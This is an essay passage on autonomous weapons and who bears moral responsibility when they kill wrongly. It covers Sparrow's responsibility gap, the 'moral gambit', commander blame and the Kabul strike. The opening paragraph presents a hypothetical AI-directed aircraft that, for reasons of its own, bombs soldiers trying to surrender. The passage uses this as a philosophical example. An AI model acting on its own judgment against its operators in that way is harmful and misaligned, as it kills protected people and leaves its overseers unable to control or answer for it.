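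Sparrow imagines an aircraft, directed by an advanced AI, that bombs soldiers who have clearly shown that they want to surrender. It does so for reasons of its own, not through a targeting error. Perhaps guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. The programmers may have warned the buyers that it could attack the wrong targets, and they can neither predict nor control what it does once it has learned from experience. The commander ordered the mission but didn't control the aircraft's choice of target. Punishing the machine would make sense only if it could suffer in a way that people found morally compelling. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough that their commanders don't control them, but not mature enough to be responsible themselves.

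The aircraft Sparrow imagines is very different from a drone that mistakes a trailer for a tank. He accepts that if a weapon is autonomous only in the sense that people can't always predict what it will do, using it may be close enough to firing long-range artillery, where the commander accepts the risk that some shells will land in the wrong place and remains responsible if they do. He also allows that some accidents are nobody's fault, and objects only to weapons that typically make it impossible to hold anyone responsible. His responsibility gap therefore arises only if a machine makes its own choices in some stronger sense, which he admits is somewhat mysterious. Better trials could make a target recogniser more predictable, but they couldn't show who is responsible for the choices of a machine like the one he imagines.

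### Accepting blame in advance

Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard address unpredictability itself, so their account applies more directly to existing drones. As Chomanski (2023) explains in *A Moral Bind?*, they propose that the people who design, develop or deploy an autonomous weapon should knowingly accept responsibility, in advance, for effects that nobody could predict or intend. They call this a "moral gambit". Champagne and Tonkens's *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* had earlier proposed letting a person of sufficiently high standing sign a "blank check" of responsibility for such a machine.

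Taddeo and Blanchard allow the gambit only for weapons that people don't intend to be lethal. With lethal weapons, they argue, the gamble is with other people's lives, and an officer's willingness to take the blame doesn't make that acceptable. Their account is therefore an argument against using lethal autonomous drones. They reason partly that even soldiers, who may lawfully be killed, can expect an enemy who kills them to do so intentionally, not because a gamble failed. But artillery crews also gamble with other people's lives whenever they fire at a position they can't see. The argument rules out drones but not artillery only if the drones' unpredictability is different in kind or much greater, and trials might show that for a particular drone it isn't.

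An officer who volunteers to take responsibility can promise to explain a death, compensate the family or resign. But volunteering can't make her deserve blame for an accident, because blame depends on what she did. Punishing her for an error she took every care to avoid would be close to the injustice that worries Sparrow.

Chomanski doubts that armies would enforce such promises. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed Zemari Ahmadi, an aid worker, and nine other civilians, seven of them children. The Pentagon first defended the strike as necessary, then admitted it was a tragic mistake, and in December announced that it would punish nobody. Chomanski also cites a 2014 Amnesty International report, which found that American commanders decide whether cases go to trial and have little reason to pursue cases that might cast doubt on their own judgement.

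In Kabul, people chose the target, so the lack of punishment had nothing to do with autonomous software. This weakens the case for treating the responsibility gap as a problem specific to machines, and it shows that a human decision doesn't guarantee accountability. Danks told Increment that Western militaries have a strong reason not to use weapons they don't trust, because the person who deploys one will be responsible if it fails. That reason is much weaker if the person expects no consequences.

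### Blame for the launch

Another view is that a commander can be blameworthy for launching a drone when she knows its reliability is uncertain. She controls whether to launch it, where, and for how long, even though she doesn't control which trailer it mistakes for a tank. If she lacks good reason to think the risk is acceptable, she does wrong by launching it, whatever it hits. This fits the cases of negligence and recklessness above, and it doesn't require her to foresee the error or control the software. On a related problem, IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* points out that the law has long dealt with people who direct others to do harm.

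Sparrow could reply that being responsible for a risk is less than being responsible for a death. If everyone was careful, nobody deserves blame for the deaths of the family in the trailer. That is true, but nobody deserves blame when a careful driver's brakes fail without warning either. A commander who isn't to blame can still owe the relatives an explanation, and the official who approved the programme still has to defend the expected number of deaths.

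The view is harder to apply when nobody knows the error rate. If the army could have tested the drone, launching it untested among civilians is at least negligent. If testing was impossible, the commander has to compare the drone with her other weapons, whose error rates may be just as poorly known. Choosing the drone is then not necessarily worse, but she should prefer options that limit the harm if she is wrong, such as a smaller search area or a shorter time limit.

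Responsibility can also be hard to assign because many people contribute to a failure. Suppose a drone attacks a harvester it has mistaken for a military vehicle. A developer left farm machinery out of the training images, a tester reported only average results, which hid the weakness, an official approved the drone for rural areas, and a commander launched it during the August harvest. Each can point to someone else's mistake. Good records would at least show what each of them knew.

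### Objections that no test could answer

In *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong*, Robillard (2017) separates worries that depend on circumstances, such as proliferation, from the claim that something is wrong with autonomous weapons in principle. The objection that a drone makes too many false engagements depends on circumstances. Evidence that the rate is low enough in the relevant conditions could answer it, provided the risk is fairly shared.

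According to Robillard's *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2017), Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser make two claims of the second kind. One is that nobody can codify moral reasoning, so nobody can program a machine to reason morally. Evidence could answer part of this claim, because recognisers don't need written rules and testers could compare a drone's choices with those of experienced military lawyers. But if the lawyers disagree about 15% of the scenes, the test has no agreed right answer for those scenes, and more trials won't produce one. An army can avoid the problem by giving the drone tasks that need little moral judgement, such as attacking uncrewed radars at sea.

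The other claim is that machines cannot act for the right reasons. A soldier who hates an ethnic group might join the army to kill its members, but only ever shoot lawful targets. Many people would say that something is wrong with his killings even though he makes no mistakes. If acting for the right reasons matters in this way, no trial could answer the objection, because even a drone that never makes a false engagement doesn't act for moral reasons at all.

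One reply is that the relevant reasons belong to people. A shell has no reasons either, and a commander who fires it to stop an attack may act for a good one. The reply works well if she sends a drone after a particular formation. It is weaker if she sends it to destroy whatever military vehicles it finds over three hours, since her reason is then general and nobody considers the particular people who die. Robillard argues that the claims by Sparrow and by Purves and his colleagues rest on an incoherent picture of the weapon, and the picture does seem inconsistent. If the drone makes its own decisions, it is odd to deny that it could be responsible for them, and if it doesn't, its lack of good reasons matters less than the reasons of the people who built and launched it. The best reason to doubt this dilemma is that child soldiers seem to make real decisions without being fully responsible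 for them.

Respect raises a similar issue, and a weapon's error rate is irrelevant to it. Sparrow's *Robots and respect* (2016) re-examines the ethical case against autonomous weapons and objects that they fail to express respect for enemy combatants, or even express disrespect. A response to him, also titled *Robots and Respect* (2016), argues that accepted weapons are no different in this way. A landmine or a missile fired from beyond the horizon also kills people nobody has looked at. Critics of autonomous weapons can accept the comparison and conclude that some older weapons are wrong too.

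Reliability can still affect what an army should do, even if these objections are correct. Purves and his colleagues claim only that such weapons are wrong unless something outweighs the objection. Suppose an army could show that a drone would kill 20 civilians where artillery would kill 60. Saving 40 lives might justify using a weapon that can't act for the right reasons. If the army knows only that the drone would kill between 10 and 90 civilians, it can't show that using the drone would save any lives, so its case for overriding the objection is weaker, even though the objection itself is no stronger.

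Uncertainty directly harms the people at risk and the relatives of the dead. When nobody knows which vehicles the software misjudges, nobody can warn their drivers or keep the drone away from them. When the drone leaves no record, the relatives can't learn whether an accident, negligence or an order caused the death, even if one person is fully to blame.

But if a commander deliberately sends a drone to attack a crowded market, its error rate doesn't affect her guilt, because a more reliable drone would kill more of the people she meant to kill.
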